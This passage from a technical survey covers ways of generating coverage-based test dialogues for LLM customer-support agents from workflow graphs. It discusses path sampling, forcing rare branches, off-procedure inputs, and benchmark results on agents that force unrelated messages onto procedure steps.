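3. From the current node $v$, move to a next node $w$ with probability $P(w)/P(v)$.
4. Repeat step 3 until the walk reaches an end node.

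In the refund workflow without retries, the walk reaches the manager's denial with probability

$$\frac67 \times \frac56 \times \frac35 \times \frac13 = \frac17.$$

The factors are the probabilities of finding the order, of a recent purchase, of an amount over $200 and of a denial. Multiplying them cancels the intermediate terms and leaves one over the total number of paths. The product is the same for all the other paths.

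If the graph has a loop, the counts must also depend on how many retries the customer has left. With one retry left, six of the lookup's 14 completions follow a successful lookup and eight follow a failed one, so the walk continues to the 30-day check with probability 6/14. Gaudel handles loops similarly, by fixing the length of the path and counting completions for each number of remaining steps.

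The tester can handle infeasible paths without changing the counts, by discarding any that the walk produces and drawing again. The feasible paths will still be equally likely. In the version of the workflow with a payout step, this discards two draws in nine on average. The method becomes slow only if most paths are infeasible.

Uniform drawing, however, rarely tests a branch that leads to only a few of the paths. Suppose the onboarding procedure with ten yes/no questions began with an eligibility check that turned some customers away immediately. The graph would have 1,025 paths, and only one would be the early refusal. A uniform draw would test that refusal about once in a thousand dialogues, while an equal-branch walk would test it in half of them. *Some approximations in Model Checking and Testing* (2013) notes that drawing paths uniformly is not necessarily the best way to cover nodes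 or edges.

*An Approximation-based Approach for the Random Exploration of Large Models* (Bernard, Héam and Kouchnarenko, 2018) compared these methods on models of communication protocols. On a model with 86 states, the equal-branch walk needed 2,451 paths on average to visit every state, while the uniform draw needed 92. On another with 120 states, the equal-branch walk needed about 51 and the uniform draw about 116, so the better choice depends on the shape of the graph.

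They also tested a sampling method biased towards coverage, which first chooses a state and then draws uniformly among the paths through it. A linear program sets the probability of choosing each state so that the state hardest to reach becomes as likely as possible. This method needed about 30 paths on the smaller model and 50 on the larger one. The calculation takes a lot of computation for big graphs, but Bernard and colleagues found that estimates from a sample of paths usually work almost as well.

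For the branches of the refund workflow, no distribution can raise $p_{\min}$ above 1/5, because each dialogue ends with only one of five branches. Choosing at random among the five paths of the greedy covering set achieves this limit. But it would take about 11 draws on average to obtain all five paths, and a tester who has the list can run each of them once. Random sampling makes more sense for graphs too large for a covering set, or for extra dialogues that try new combinations of branches.

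### ALMITA and the walk towards less-visited nodes

*Automated test generation to evaluate tool-augmented LLMs as conversational AI agents* (Arcadinho, Aparício and Almeida, 2024) presents one of the first pipelines to derive tests for LLM agents from graphs of support procedures. The pipeline produced ALMITA, a test set for customer-support agents, using GPT-4 for all generation.

GPT-4 generated intents, such as an order that hasn't arrived, and wrote two procedures for each. It then listed the tools each procedure needs and converted the procedure into a flowgraph. The nodes of a flowgraph are the agent's messages and tool calls, and its edges are the customer's replies and the tools' results. GPT-4 converted the flowgraph into a conversation graph, in which the customer's messages are nodes too, so that a path reads like the outline of a dialogue. The pipeline added some messages from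 customers who stray from the procedure or try to manipulate the agent, then sampled paths and had GPT-4 write a conversation for each.

The sampling works like this:

1. Give every node a weight of 1.
2. From the current node, choose the next one with a probability inversely proportional to its weight.
3. Add 1 to the weight of the chosen node.
4. At an end node, save the path and begin another one, keeping the weights.

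Suppose the first path drawn from the refund workflow is the $60 kettle refund. The 30-day check now has a weight of 2, and the retry question still has a weight of 1. In the next dialogue, the first lookup therefore fails with probability

$$\frac{1/1}{1/1 + 1/2} = \frac23.$$

This rule spreads visits across nodes, but it doesn't guarantee that the sample covers every path or even every branch. In the refund workflow, refusals of old orders and denials by the manager lead to the same end node. Each refusal adds weight to that node and makes a denial less likely the next time the walk reaches the manager, so the denial settles at about 7%, below the 8.3% of the equal-branch walk. If the denial had its own end node, it would settle at about 10%. A tester can avoid the problem by putting the weights on branches instead of nodes, though this wouldn't ensure that a retry and an approval occur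 in the same dialogue.

Arcadinho and colleagues write that sampling paths ensures path coverage, but they report no coverage figure and acknowledge that they didn't measure the diversity of their tests.

Automatic checks and two human reviewers removed faulty items at several stages:

| Item | Generated | Left after automatic checks | Left after human review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procedures | 168 | no check | 132 |
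| Procedures with their tools | 132 | 98 | 70 |
| Flowgraphs | 70 | 55 | 49 |
| Conversation graphs | 49 | 33 | 26 or 33 |
| Conversations | 217 | no check | 192 |

The entry is uncertain because the paper contradicts itself. According to the text, reviewers removed seven conversation graphs, but the table shows no removals. The final test set contains 192 conversations from 18 procedures, which cover only 14 of the original 84 intents. Arcadinho and colleagues don't analyse which kinds of intents were lost. Longer procedures have more places for an error, so intents with complicated procedures may well have been lost more often.

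To test whether the graphs helped, Arcadinho and colleagues also had GPT-4 write 50 conversations directly from the procedures. Reviewers accepted 34 of these (68%), compared with 192 of the 217 based on graphs (88%). The comparison somewhat favors the graphs because reviewers had already removed faulty flowgraphs, so they also give an adjusted figure of 78%. If reviewers did remove seven conversation graphs, adjusting for those too would lower the figure to about 62%, below the 68% achieved without graphs. This adjustment assumes that a faulty graph never yields a valid conversation, which is pessimistic. Still, it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the graphs and how much from the people who checked them.

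A version of the test set without human review kept 52 intents and 407 conversations. The tested models' scores on this version and the reviewed one had a correlation of 0.98, so the lost intents made little difference to the ranking of models. This is of little help to a company that wants to know whether its agent handles each intent, because a correct ranking doesn't show how an agent would handle the missing ones.

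The pipeline cuts each conversation into tests of the agent's next message or tool call. GPT-4o, the best model in 2024, passed 88.9% of these tests but completed only 14.1% of conversations without a mistake. These numbers are now out of date, and part of the gap may come from marking valid replies wrong because their wording differed from the reference.

### Walks weighted by estimated frequencies

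A designer can also set the branch probabilities directly. *Simulating Task-Oriented Dialogues with State Transition Graphs and Large Language Models* (Samarinas, Promthaw and colleagues, 2024) presents SynTOD, which generates training dialogues through random walks on a weighted graph. The weights can come from real conversations or from the designer's judgment. *Leveraging Graph Structures and Large Language Models...* (Medjad, Yun and colleagues, 2025) presents GraphTOD, in which the user writes the graph in a simple text format and the program picks the customer's next action at random from those the current node permits. Medjad and colleagues assessed 150 generated dialogues for naturalness, coherence and understandability, but did not assess how much of the graphs the dialogues covered.

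In *De l’outil au scénario*, Gallot and Jourdain (2026) generate tests from an agent's tools, without a written procedure. Their main example is a weather assistant with seven tools from the French weather service, Météo-France. They connect two tools if the output of one can serve as input to the other, as when a place search returns the coordinates that a forecast needs. A language model then estimates the probability of each move, including moves back to the user. The result is a first-order Markov chain, in which the next step depends only on the current one.

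A random walk on this chain produces a sequence of tool calls. Language models turn the sequence into a customer's story, using results from real calls to the tools. Another model rejects stories that are implausible or contain invented values. Gallot and Jourdain obtained 50 tasks from 500 candidate sequences. The tasks used six of the seven tools, all but the one that explains the terms and colours in weather warnings.

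Gallot and Jourdain attribute the gap to the tool's low probability, since the chain moves to it from the user's turn only 4% of the time. This is probably not the whole explanation. Every walk begins at the user's turn, and the results list 135 attempts that reached the final filter. About five of those should have begun with the missing tool, and the chance that none did is only about 1 in 250. The filter, which rejected 85 of the 135 attempts, may therefore have removed the tool's few appearances. (The discussion gives a higher rejection rate of 90%.)

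The same thing could happen in the refund workflow if a model that checks plausibility rejected customers who mistype an order ID. A tester should therefore measure coverage after filtering and generate replacements for whatever the filter removed. Gallot and Jourdain acknowledge that their method doesn't guarantee coverage. They also point out that a chain without memory often produces odd sequences that waste many model calls, such as a search for a place whose coordinates the agent already has.

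### Dividing dialogues between intents

Suppose the shop's agent also diagnoses faulty appliances and changes delivery addresses. Refunds have 7 paths, fault diagnosis has 40 and address changes have 2. Refunds make up 70% of the traffic, diagnosis 10% and address changes 20%. The tester can afford 120 dialogues and could divide them in several ways:

| Intent | Paths | Equal shares | By path count | By traffic | One per path, rest by traffic |
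|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund | 7 | 40 | 17 | 84 | 57 |
| Fault diagnosis | 40 | 40 | 98 | 12 | 47 |
| Address change | 2 | 40 | 5 | 24 | 16 |

Dividing the dialogues by traffic makes full path coverage impossible, because the diagnosis intent gets only 12 dialogues for its 40 paths. Equal shares give it 40 dialogues, enough for one per path. But if the tester draws the paths at random, some will repeat, and 40 draws will cover only about 25 different paths on average. Even 98 draws would miss about three.

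Dividing the dialogues among intents by path count gives each path about the same number, but leaves only five for address changes, which make up a fifth of the traffic. If all five succeed, the true failure rate could still easily be 20% or more. Path counts also depend on how the tester draws the graph. Allowing one retry in the graph doubles the number of refund paths and raises the number of refund dialogues from 17 to 30, although neither the agent nor its customers have changed.

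The allocation in the last column gives each of the 49 paths one dialogue, then divides the remaining 71 in proportion to traffic. This is probably a sensible default for most agents, because it covers every path and still puts most of the repeat dialogues on the intents customers use most. A tester could move some of those 71 dialogues to intents where mistakes have serious consequences. If there isn't enough money for one dialogue per path, the tester can start with a set of paths that covers every branch.

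The division also affects the overall success rate. Suppose the agent succeeds in 98% of refund dialogues, 80% of diagnoses and 99% of address changes, whichever paths the tester picks. Its expected score is 92% with equal shares, 83% with shares by path count and 96% with shares by traffic. A tester should therefore report each intent separately. To estimate how often real customers succeed, the tester can weight the results by traffic:

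$$0.70 \times 0.98 + 0.10 \times 0.80 + 0.20 \times 0.99 \approx 0.96.$$

In practice, success also varies between the paths of an intent, so an accurate estimate would need weights for the paths too.

### Intent collapse

If a tester asks a language model for a varied set of test dialogues, the set is often badly unbalanced. When Samarinas and colleagues generated dialogues for a cooking assistant from a single prompt, some intents hardly occurred and others occurred more often than intended. A model trained on those dialogues recognised users' intents 76% of the time, compared with 96% for a model trained on dialogues from the graph.

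*Coverage-Aware Test Generation for Conversational AI Agents*, listed on the website of the machine-learning conference ICML, calls this problem intent collapse. A generator that reads an agent's documents and writes all the test scenarios in one pass tends to focus on the most prominent topic. For the shop, it would probably write many variations on a simple refund and few or no diagnoses.

The paper's system, Scenario Studio, first builds a graph of everything the agent can do. It then generates scenarios in rounds, tracking which intents they have covered and directing each new round towards those they haven't. In a test on a general support assistant, its scenarios covered 110 of the 127 customer queries in a reference list (86.6%). Scenarios from DeepEval Synthesizer, an existing generator, covered 20 (15.7%).

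The comparison with DeepEval probably exaggerates how much the steering contributes. With a comparable model, Scenario Studio outperformed prompts to GPT-5.2 by 14.9 percentage points, so a strong model with a suitable prompt can apparently avoid much of the collapse. The support assistant also covers at least seven families of intents, so a poor generator can miss many of them. Intent collapse should matter less for the paper's other test agent, which only books rides.

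Scenario Studio can also consolidate its scenarios, which removed 31–37% of them and slightly improved coverage. Deleting scenarios can't increase coverage, so the consolidation presumably also rewrites some of those it keeps, or the improvement is noise from the models that judge coverage. Either way, the removed scenarios added little to intent coverage. They may still have been useful for path coverage, because two refund requests with the same intent can follow different paths, one to an approval and the other to a denial. A tester should check which paths a scenario exercises before deleting it.

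### Dialogues that combine intents

Real customers often want more than one thing. A customer might get a refund for her armchair and then ask for a new delivery address on her kettle order. If the agent changes the address on the armchair order instead, tests that each cover only one intent will never reveal the fault. This fault resembles the earlier confusion of order IDs, except that the two IDs now belong to different requests.

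The number of combinations grows quickly. With 7 refund paths, 40 diagnosis paths and 2 address paths, there are $7 \times 40 \times 2 = 560$ ways to choose one of each. The customer can raise the three requests in six orders, which makes 3,360 dialogues.

Pairwise coverage is a common way to reduce the number of tests. It requires every pair of values from different factors to occur together in at least one test, but not every combination of three or more. Its benefit is limited here because combining each of the 7 refund paths with each of the 40 diagnosis paths takes at least 280 dialogues.

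It is more practical to combine outcomes instead of paths. The refund workflow has four ends. Suppose a diagnosis can end in three ways (fixed, not fixed or a technician's visit) and an address change in two (changed or rejected). There are 24 combinations, but 12 dialogues can cover all pairs:

| Refund ends in | Fixed | Not fixed | Technician |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refunded | changed | rejected | changed |
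| Refused | rejected | changed | rejected |
| Order kept | changed | rejected | changed |
| Given up | rejected | changed | rejected |

Each cell is one dialogue and shows how its address change ends. Every row and every column contains both results, so each refund outcome and each diagnosis outcome occurs with both. Running the 12 dialogues again with the requests in reverse order would show whether the order matters. The dialogues could still miss a fault that requires three particular outcomes, just as edge-pair coverage missed the order-ID fault.

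The customer's persona can be another factor. Barres and colleagues randomly give the customer in each τ²-bench telecom task no persona, a persona who knows the subject fairly well, or one with little technical knowledge. This balances the personas on average, but a pairwise design would guarantee that each kind of complaint occurs with each persona.

*IntellAgent* (Levi and Kadar, 2025) combines the rules of a policy instead of complete intents. A language model extracts the rules from the agent's instructions and rates the difficulty of each. It then scores every pair from 1 to 10 for how likely the two rules are to matter in the same conversation. The rules and scores form a policy graph. Unlike the edges of a workflow graph, its edges don't specify the order of steps.

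To create a test, IntellAgent draws a target difficulty and picks the first rule uniformly. It then walks to further rules with probabilities proportional to the scores, until their total difficulty reaches the target. In one retail example, the walk combined the rule for changing a default address with the rule against handling other people's accounts. In the resulting test, a customer wants to update her address and, while doing so, asks about her husband's recent order.

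Levi and Kadar compared this weighted walk with two other ways of choosing the next rule. Choosing uniformly tended to bring together unrelated rules, while always taking the highest score selected rules clustered tightly around one topic. The weighted walk is a compromise, but it doesn't guarantee that the less likely pairs are sampled. For example, in a graph with 30 rules, if one neighbour of a rule has a score of 1 and the other 28 have an average score of 5, the walk moves to the low-scoring neighbour with a probability of 1 in 141.

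IntellAgent generated 1,000 tests each for the airline and retail policies of τ-bench. The success rates of six models correlated strongly with their τ-bench results (0.98 for airline and 0.92 for retail). All the models also had trouble with rules about obtaining the user's consent, a weakness that τ-bench doesn't measure. A refund agent that skips the confirmation question would break such a rule.

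Levi and Kadar don't report how many rules or pairs of rules the 1,000 tests exercised. They could probably work it out from existing data, since a model reviews each finished dialogue and lists the rules it actually tested. The scores for pairs are also a language model's guesses, and Levi and Kadar leave deriving them from real conversations to future work.

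## Producing rare branches and off-procedure inputs on purpose

Testers use the term "edge case" for at least three different things. One is a rare branch, such as a manager's denial, which occurs in about one refund dialogue in 256. Another is a rare combination of branches that are each more common, such as a retry followed by a manager's approval and a final yes. A third is an off-procedure input, for which the graph has no edge, such as a customer answering the confirmation question by asking for store credit.

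Branch coverage guarantees that a suite takes each rare branch, but not each rare combination of branches. Testers need a path criterion or a separate obligation to guarantee a combination, such as the one that triggers the order-ID fault. No criterion described so far requires an off-procedure input, because testers derive the obligations from the graph, so even a suite that runs every path need not include a customer who wants store credit. Testers have to add such inputs separately, as Arcadinho and colleagues did with some of the customer messages in ALMITA and Lin and colleagues do at the nodes and edges of a mined graph.

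### Four ways to force a branch

A tester can force a branch, such as a manager's denial, in four ways, and most tests combine several of them.

| Method | Example in the refund workflow | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Set the data | Create a recent order for $250 | The data don't quite meet the branch's condition |
| Fix a tool's reply | The approval tool returns "denied" | The reply hides a wrong value in the agent's call |
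| Constrain the simulated customer | She gives a wrong order ID first | She ignores the instruction |
| Start from a saved state | Begin just after the manager's denial | The earlier steps go untested |

*EDGEGEN* (Abichandani, Chong and colleagues, 2026) generates requests that a company's rules forbid, then uses a language model to search the database for a customer whose records fit. In one airline case, a customer wants to cancel a return flight and asks about compensation. The model found a regular member with an economy ticket and no insurance who had booked too long ago to cancel, so the agent must refuse both requests. If the database holds no suitable record, the system draws a different scenario. That is reasonable for producing varied tasks, but it could silently drop a branch from a coverage suite. A tester with a list of coverage obligations should create the missing record instead.

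To force a branch by setting a tool's reply, the tester must know which part of the reply decides the branch. *ToolWeave* (Khandelwal, Punnavajhala and colleagues, 2026) finds these parts automatically by scanning each tool's output format for simple fields, such as true/false values or fixed lists of options, and ignoring fields such as IDs. It then picks a value for a field and writes a plan in which the matching tool call comes next. For example, after an attempt to create a support ticket, the next call retrieves the ticket's details if the attempt succeeded or lists existing tickets if it failed.

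ToolWeave produces training dialogues, so its plan can also specify the assistant's next call. In a test, only the reply should be fixed, because the agent should choose the next step. The output format also omits some conditions. A scan could identify "approved" and "denied" as the manager's two answers, but the $200 threshold appears only in the refund policy.

A prepared reply can hide a mistake in the agent's call, as can the fixed lookup results discussed earlier. Balaji and colleagues found agents that copied an example value from a tool's description, such as a credit score of 700, when the customer had said 720. Their score penalises the wrong value, but a test that checked only which branch the agent took would miss it.

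A simulated customer follows a planned course best when it gets some guidance during the dialogue. In *TurnFlow* (2026), a benchmark in which users change or extend their requests, a simulator guided this way followed the plan substantially better than one given only a prompt or one with actions assigned in advance.

*PersonaChatBench* (Deng, Li et al., 2026) compares different kinds of simulated customers by starting them from the same saved state. In five of its six domains, it saves the assistant's first reply and the state of any tools the assistant used, then continues from there with each customer. Each assistant under test produces its own opening, which avoids the weakness of scripted ones. A refund tester could let the agent reach the manager's denial once, save the messages and the shop's data then, and continue with ten customers who react differently. The earlier branches would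 still count as run only once, and the tester would need to save a new state after each update to the agent.

### The manager's denial as a test case

Suppose a customer wants a refund for order 6031, a $250 coffee machine she bought ten days ago. The test fixes the date so that the order stays inside the 30-day window. The approval tool returns "denied" every time the agent asks about this order, so that the agent can't get a different answer by asking again.

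The simulated customer gives the right order ID immediately, so the lookup succeeds. After the refusal, she presses for the money in up to three messages. She first says she is disappointed, then says someone in the shop promised her the refund, and finally asks for an exception. Her instructions forbid her to invent facts that could change the right answer, such as a dangerous fault in the machine.

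The agent should look up the order, ask the manager, tell the customer about the denial and stick to it. The oracle fails the run if the agent makes any refund call for order 6031, whatever the amount. If it checked only for a refund of $250, it would miss an agent that paid $125 twice or offered $200 as a compromise. The oracle must also find the "denied" reply, the witness for this branch, in the trajectory.

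The refund graph ends the dialogue at the refusal, so the customer's protests after it are off-procedure inputs. The test has already covered the denial before the protests begin, so it is useful to record separately whether the dialogue reached the denial, whether the agent refused, and whether the agent still hadn't paid after the last protest. A customer could also press earlier by claiming that the manager has already approved the refund, which would test whether the agent skips the approval call.

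An agent that refuses every large refund would pass this test. The tester can catch it with a second test that is identical except that the approval tool returns "approved".

*AgenticQwen* (Lyu, Wang et al., 2026) generates cases of this kind automatically to train small models. Given a branch, a language model works out what would trigger it, then writes the data, the customer's instructions and the agent's policy to match. In one example, a coach asks the agent to nominate a player for an all-state team and update his profile. The player has a disciplinary hold and a grade average of 2.8, below the 3.0 the policy requires, but the coach claims that the academic office has confirmed his eligibility. The agent passes if it updates the profile and never calls the nomination tool, so an agent that refuses both requests fails.

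The policy in these cases contains only the rules needed for the chosen path. This probably makes the cases easier than real work, where the agent has to find the relevant rule among many others. Testers who use this method should give the agent the full policy.

### Choosing rare branches by consequence

A large workflow may have more rare branches than a tester can examine closely, and frequency alone is a poor guide to which matter most. A better measure is the expected loss from a branch:

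$$\text{expected loss} = \text{frequency} \times \text{failure rate} \times \text{cost per failure}.$$

Suppose the shop handles 100,000 refund dialogues a year. Under the assumed shares, managers deny about 391 requests, and 2,174 customers give up after a failed lookup. Suppose the agent mishandles half of each group, a wrong payout costs $350 on average, and a customer who leaves without help costs $5 in extra support. The shop then loses about $68,000 a year on the denials and $5,400 on the failed lookups. The denials cost over twelve times as much in total, although they are less than a fifth as common.

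The tester doesn't know the failure rate in advance, so they can reasonably start with the same guess for every branch and update it as results come in. Past frequencies can also be misleading, because many more customers would press the agent after a denial if they learned that doing so produced a refund.

Some failures are also harder to undo than others. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) measures the unwanted side effects of agents' actions and separates those that stay inside the workspace from those that leave it, such as a stray reply to a customer. By the same reasoning, a wrong internal note matters less than a payout that the shop can't recover.

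Handwritten tests may leave out refusals altogether. Abichandani and colleagues compared ten human-written airline scenarios with ten generated by their own system. None of the human-written scenarios tested a refusal of compensation or a false claim by the customer, while four of the generated ones tested a refusal and three tested a false claim. The samples are very small, but the result fits the common worry that people mostly write tests in which the customer gets what she wants.

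EDGEGEN also tests combinations of rules. It keeps the five most important rules of a policy, which gives $2^5 = 32$ possible sets of rules to challenge, including the empty set. A language model then removes the sets that contradict themselves. For the main experiments, Abichandani and colleagues generated 15 tasks per benchmark, which covered at most 15 of the 32 sets. Their prompt for extracting rules also favours rules that are relevant in many test cases, so a rule that rarely applies but protects a lot of money could be left out before sampling begins.

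When a tester chooses cases by their consequences, the suite contains far more denials than real traffic does, so the tester must reweight the results before using them to estimate how often real customers succeed.

### Keeping a case plausible and its label right

Every forced case has a label that states which branch it should take and what the agent should do there. The label can become wrong during the dialogue. For example, if the customer with the $250 order offers to return only $150 worth, the manager's denial may no longer apply.

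EDGEGEN checks each task twice before accepting it. One check confirms that the customer, order and other details exist in the database, except where the customer is supposed to say something false. The other confirms that the agent can give the expected response with its tools and that, for a refusal, the data justify it. Generating an airline task this way took about 144 seconds, compared with less than a second for a simple prompt without these checks.

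Even so, when Abichandani and colleagues examined dialogues that a judge model had marked as fully successful, only 6 of 10 airline dialogues and 4 of 10 from a phone-management benchmark were correct. The others had loose pass conditions, missing details or mistakes by the judge. Failure verdicts were somewhat more reliable, since the agent was at fault in 10 of 15 failed airline dialogues and 9 of 12 failed phone-management ones. The samples are small, but a tester should not accept a generated oracle without reading some of its verdicts.

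A case can also have real data and the wrong label. One extracted rule barred passengers from exceeding the free baggage allowance, although the airline's policy permits extra bags for $50 each. A test based on this rule would penalise an agent for correctly selling an extra bag. In one of the published sample tasks, a customer books a trip from Savannah to Turin. The task's label lists two violated policies, one on giving the reservation number and one on the baggage allowance, but nothing in the request conflicts with either. The pass conditions concern airport codes and the flight search, so they don't check these policies either.

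Small errors in values can change which branch a workflow takes. In a sample of 200 ToolWeave dialogues, 20% contained a wrong value in a tool call, compared with 46.5% for an earlier method that Khandelwal and colleagues reimplemented. In one ToolWeave dialogue, a payment of $201.40 became 20140. The same error in the refund workflow would turn $60 into 6,000 and send the request to a manager.

Lyu and colleagues keep a generated task only if a strong model can solve it while following the intended branch. This shows that the task is possible, but like Laskar and colleagues' selection with GPT-5.5, it probably also removes valid tasks that are too hard for the model. *MANTRA* (2026), which samples its scenarios from a graph of a procedural manual, instead validates its compliance checks with a constraint solver. For the refund workflow, ordinary code can run the fixture's data through the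 branch conditions and confirm that they lead to the expected path. The tester should also check the finished dialogue, in case the customer said something that changed the right answer.

Plausibility is harder to check by program. Balaji and colleagues had a language model rate their synthetic conversations with a rubric that contact centres use for quality control. The conversations scored 84%, similar to real ones. But the rubric mostly rates the agent, on criteria such as empathy, clarity and whether the agent resolved the request. A polite, efficient conversation could therefore score well even if the customer behaved unrealistically. People who handle real refund requests are probably better judges of whether the customer is plausible.

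### Off-procedure inputs and forced mapping

*DIAGFLOWBENCH* (Gil de Avalle, Maruster and colleagues, 2026) measures what happens when a user leaves a procedure that a model otherwise follows fairly well. It uses 50 anonymised flowcharts for diagnosing factory equipment, taken from a manufacturer's maintenance documents. The flowcharts have 7 to 60 nodes, with two to four branches at each decision.

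The benchmark selects paths by greedy set cover, with the aim of covering every decision branch. To stop large flowcharts from dominating, it limits each one to

$$\max(2,\ \text{number of decisions} + 2)$$

paths. This produced 507 paths. The limit may have left some branches uncovered. If all decisions were two-way, greedy selection would need at most one path more than the number of decisions, because each chosen path adds a new branch and is therefore linearly independent of the others. But every further branch at a three-way or four-way decision can require another path, and the limit leaves room for only one. In 38 of the 50 flowcharts, the number of paths is exactly at the limit.

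A language model wrote a conversation for each path and a second version with typos and abbreviations, which gave 1,013 conversations after one failure. Each then got a twin in which the factory operator sometimes leaves the procedure. Gil de Avalle and colleagues used three kinds of off-procedure input:

- A coverage gap is a symptom for which the procedure has no branch, such as a faint mark on a guide rail.
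- An undocumented malfunction is a specific fault outside the current step's conditions, such as a crack in a part.
- An unrelated question might ask where to find the safety procedures.

Another model call checked that each inserted message didn't match an outgoing edge of the current node. It rejected 437 of 2,110 messages, about one in five, so a generator meant to produce off-procedure messages often fails to produce them. These rejections left 168 conversations without a valid insertion. Two annotators then removed seven more conversations with unnatural messages, leaving 838 pairs and 1,654 off-procedure messages.

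The model under test had the full flowchart in its prompt and had to name the next step or say that the operator's observation matched no step. A judge model sorted the responses to off-procedure messages into three groups: correct abstentions, where the model recognised that the message was outside the procedure; fabrications, where it invented a step; and forced mappings, where it named a real step that the message did not justify.

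| Model | Right step on the procedure | Forced mapping | Fabrication | Correct abstention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 85.0% | 15.7% | 3.0% | 81.3% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 70.3% | 22.1% | 4.1% | 73.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 84.0% | 25.6% | 2.4% | 72.0% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 73.6% | 27.6% | 5.3% | 67.1% |
| Qwen3 235B | 73.7% | 28.8% | 6.3% | 64.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 82.8% | 29.3% | 5.0% | 65.7% |
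| GPT-4o Mini | 75.4% | 36.4% | 5.3% | 58.3% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 76.2% | 43.1% | 2.2% | 54.7% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 79.2% | 51.9% | 8.6% | 39.4% |
| Qwen3 30B | 70.1% | 67.4% | 5.1% | 27.4% |

Qwen3 30B forced about two-thirds of the off-procedure messages onto an inapplicable step, three times as many as Nemotron 3 Super. A test suite that covered every branch with cooperative operators would miss this difference, however often the tester repeated it, because it would produce only the first column of figures, where the two models are nearly equal (70.1% for Qwen3 30B and 70.3% for Nemotron).

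Forced mapping can make coverage look better than it is. Suppose the refund agent asks the customer to confirm, she asks for store credit instead, and the agent treats this as a yes and issues the refund. The tool calls match those of an ordinary refund, so a program that checks only the tool calls would record the "yes" branch as covered, although the customer never agreed. The witness for a branch that depends on the customer should therefore include the message in which she chose it.

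Every model did worst on coverage gaps, where forced mapping ranged from 24.0% to 78.2%. On unrelated questions, it was at most 10.1% for nine of the ten models and 42.7% for Qwen3 30B. Gil de Avalle and colleagues attribute the difference to wording, because a new symptom sounds much more like the procedure than a question about safety documents does. That seems plausible, but a new symptom also gives the model more reason to continue the diagnosis, and the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

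Some of the forced mappings may be defensible. The check on inserted messages considered only the edges out of the current node, while the prompt told the model to abstain if an observation matched no node in the whole flowchart. In the refund workflow, a customer at the confirmation question might say that she gave the wrong order number. The graph has no edge for this, but going back to the lookup would be sensible. The judge's labels also contain errors, mostly between forced mapping and abstention. In the worst case, these errors would shift a model's forced-mapping rate by 8.7 percentage points, without changing the ranking.

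After a forced mapping or a fabrication, the models named the right step on the next on-procedure turn only 1.0% to 9.1% of the time. The test itself may cause part of this drop, because the operator's messages are scripted and carry on as if the model had responded properly, which makes the conversation confusing. A real operator might object and help the model recover, or might follow the wrong advice and make things worse.

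Prompting helped only partly. For the three models that abstained most often, Gil de Avalle and colleagues rewrote the prompt to make deciding whether to abstain the main task. Forced mapping fell by 6.7 to 14.2 percentage points but remained between 9.0% and 11.6%. They call this the practical limit of prompting, which is a strong conclusion to draw from one alternative prompt.

A tester can list the off-procedure inputs to cover by pairing each point where the agent waits for a customer's choice with each kind of input. The refund workflow has two such points, the retry question and the confirmation, so the three kinds above give six obligations. DiagFlowBench places its messages at random, which doesn't guarantee every combination. Six tests can't represent everything customers might say, but they would show whether the agent treats a request for store credit as a yes.

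The ten models are old, so their error rates are weak evidence about current agents. The closest results for newer models measure related but different abilities. In PersonaChatBench, Deng and colleagues report customer-service scores of 94% for Gemini 3.8, 86% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 83% for GPT-6 Astra, which measure whether the agent completes a task within the policy. *Task Success Is Not Enough* reports that many models respond to an ambiguous request by taking a plausible action instead of asking, and that stronger models don't necessarily ask more often.

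*TurnFlow* reports a similar split between following a procedure and coping with a change. All nine models passed between 87% and 96% of the scenarios that required tracking several constraints, but the average pass rate was only about 25% when the user gradually extended the request or changed the goal. So forced mapping may well persist in current models, but how often it occurs is uncertain. Gil de Avalle and colleagues have released their data and code, so repeating their test on a current model should be fairly easy.

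## Testing an agent whose workflow graph is hidden or incomplete

A tester can reach full coverage of a graph and still miss part of the workflow if the graph leaves that part out. Suppose whoever drew the refund graph forgot that refunds over $200 need a manager's approval. The graph has eight branches, and four dialogues about $60 orders can cover them all. Those dialogues cover only 9 of the 12 branches in the real workflow and never involve the manager. The tester can't see this gap from the coverage figure, because it is calculated only from the branches in the graph.

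Such omissions are probably common. When Balaji and colleagues had a language model draw ten procedure graphs, three did not satisfy at least four of the five reviewers on every check. Reconstructing a procedure from recorded conversations is harder. Choubey, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Turning Conversations into Workflows*, had eight models reconstruct customer-service procedures this way. They gave each reconstruction to a simulated agent and tested the agent on every path through the true procedure. With their own prompting method, the agent reached the right outcome on 39% to 61% of the paths, depending on the model, compared with 97% when it had the true procedure.

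Those models are old, and current ones would presumably do better. The errors are still instructive because in many of them the model dropped a condition. For example, one procedure required asking for the customer's membership level only if there was no system error, but models often wrote a fixed sequence that always asked for it.

Choubey and colleagues also found that most models did best with conversations that resembled the typical one for an intent. Selecting for diversity gave worse results because unusual conversations included more mistakes by the human agents. However, filtering out those mistakes may reduce path coverage by also removing unusual but valid steps, such as a manager's denial.

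### Mining a graph from conversations

Process mining, a field that reconstructs business processes from records of events, offers a more mechanical method. *Agentic AI Process Observability* (2025) applies it to agents' recorded tool calls. Lin and colleagues apply it to chat text alone in their testing tool, AgentEval, which works like this:

1. A language model reads all the collected conversations and writes a shared list of labels, such as "ask to confirm".
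2. It labels each turn with what the customer did and what the agent did.
3. A program creates one node for each distinct agent label and counts how often it occurs.
4. Whenever one agent activity directly follows another in a conversation, the program adds an edge between them, or adds one to the count of an existing edge. It also records the customer's action on the edge.
5. The program marks the activities that began or ended a conversation.

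The result is a directly-follows graph. The last three steps involve only counting, so any judgment is made in the labeling. The graph can include only what appears in the chat. In the refund workflow, a tester would see that the agent asks some customers to confirm and refuses others, but might not see why.

Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Automata from Agent Traces*, give a bound on how many conversations are enough. If the complete graph has $r$ edges and each appears in a conversation with probability at least $p$, then

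$$N \ge \frac{1}{p}\ln\frac{r}{\delta}$$

independent conversations reveal every edge with probability at least $1-\delta$. For a coding agent with 51 edges, a minimum probability of 1% and 95% confidence, this gives 693 conversations. For the 13 edges of the refund workflow, with real traffic and the manager's denial as the rarest edge, it gives about 1,420. The bound is cautious, so fewer will often do.

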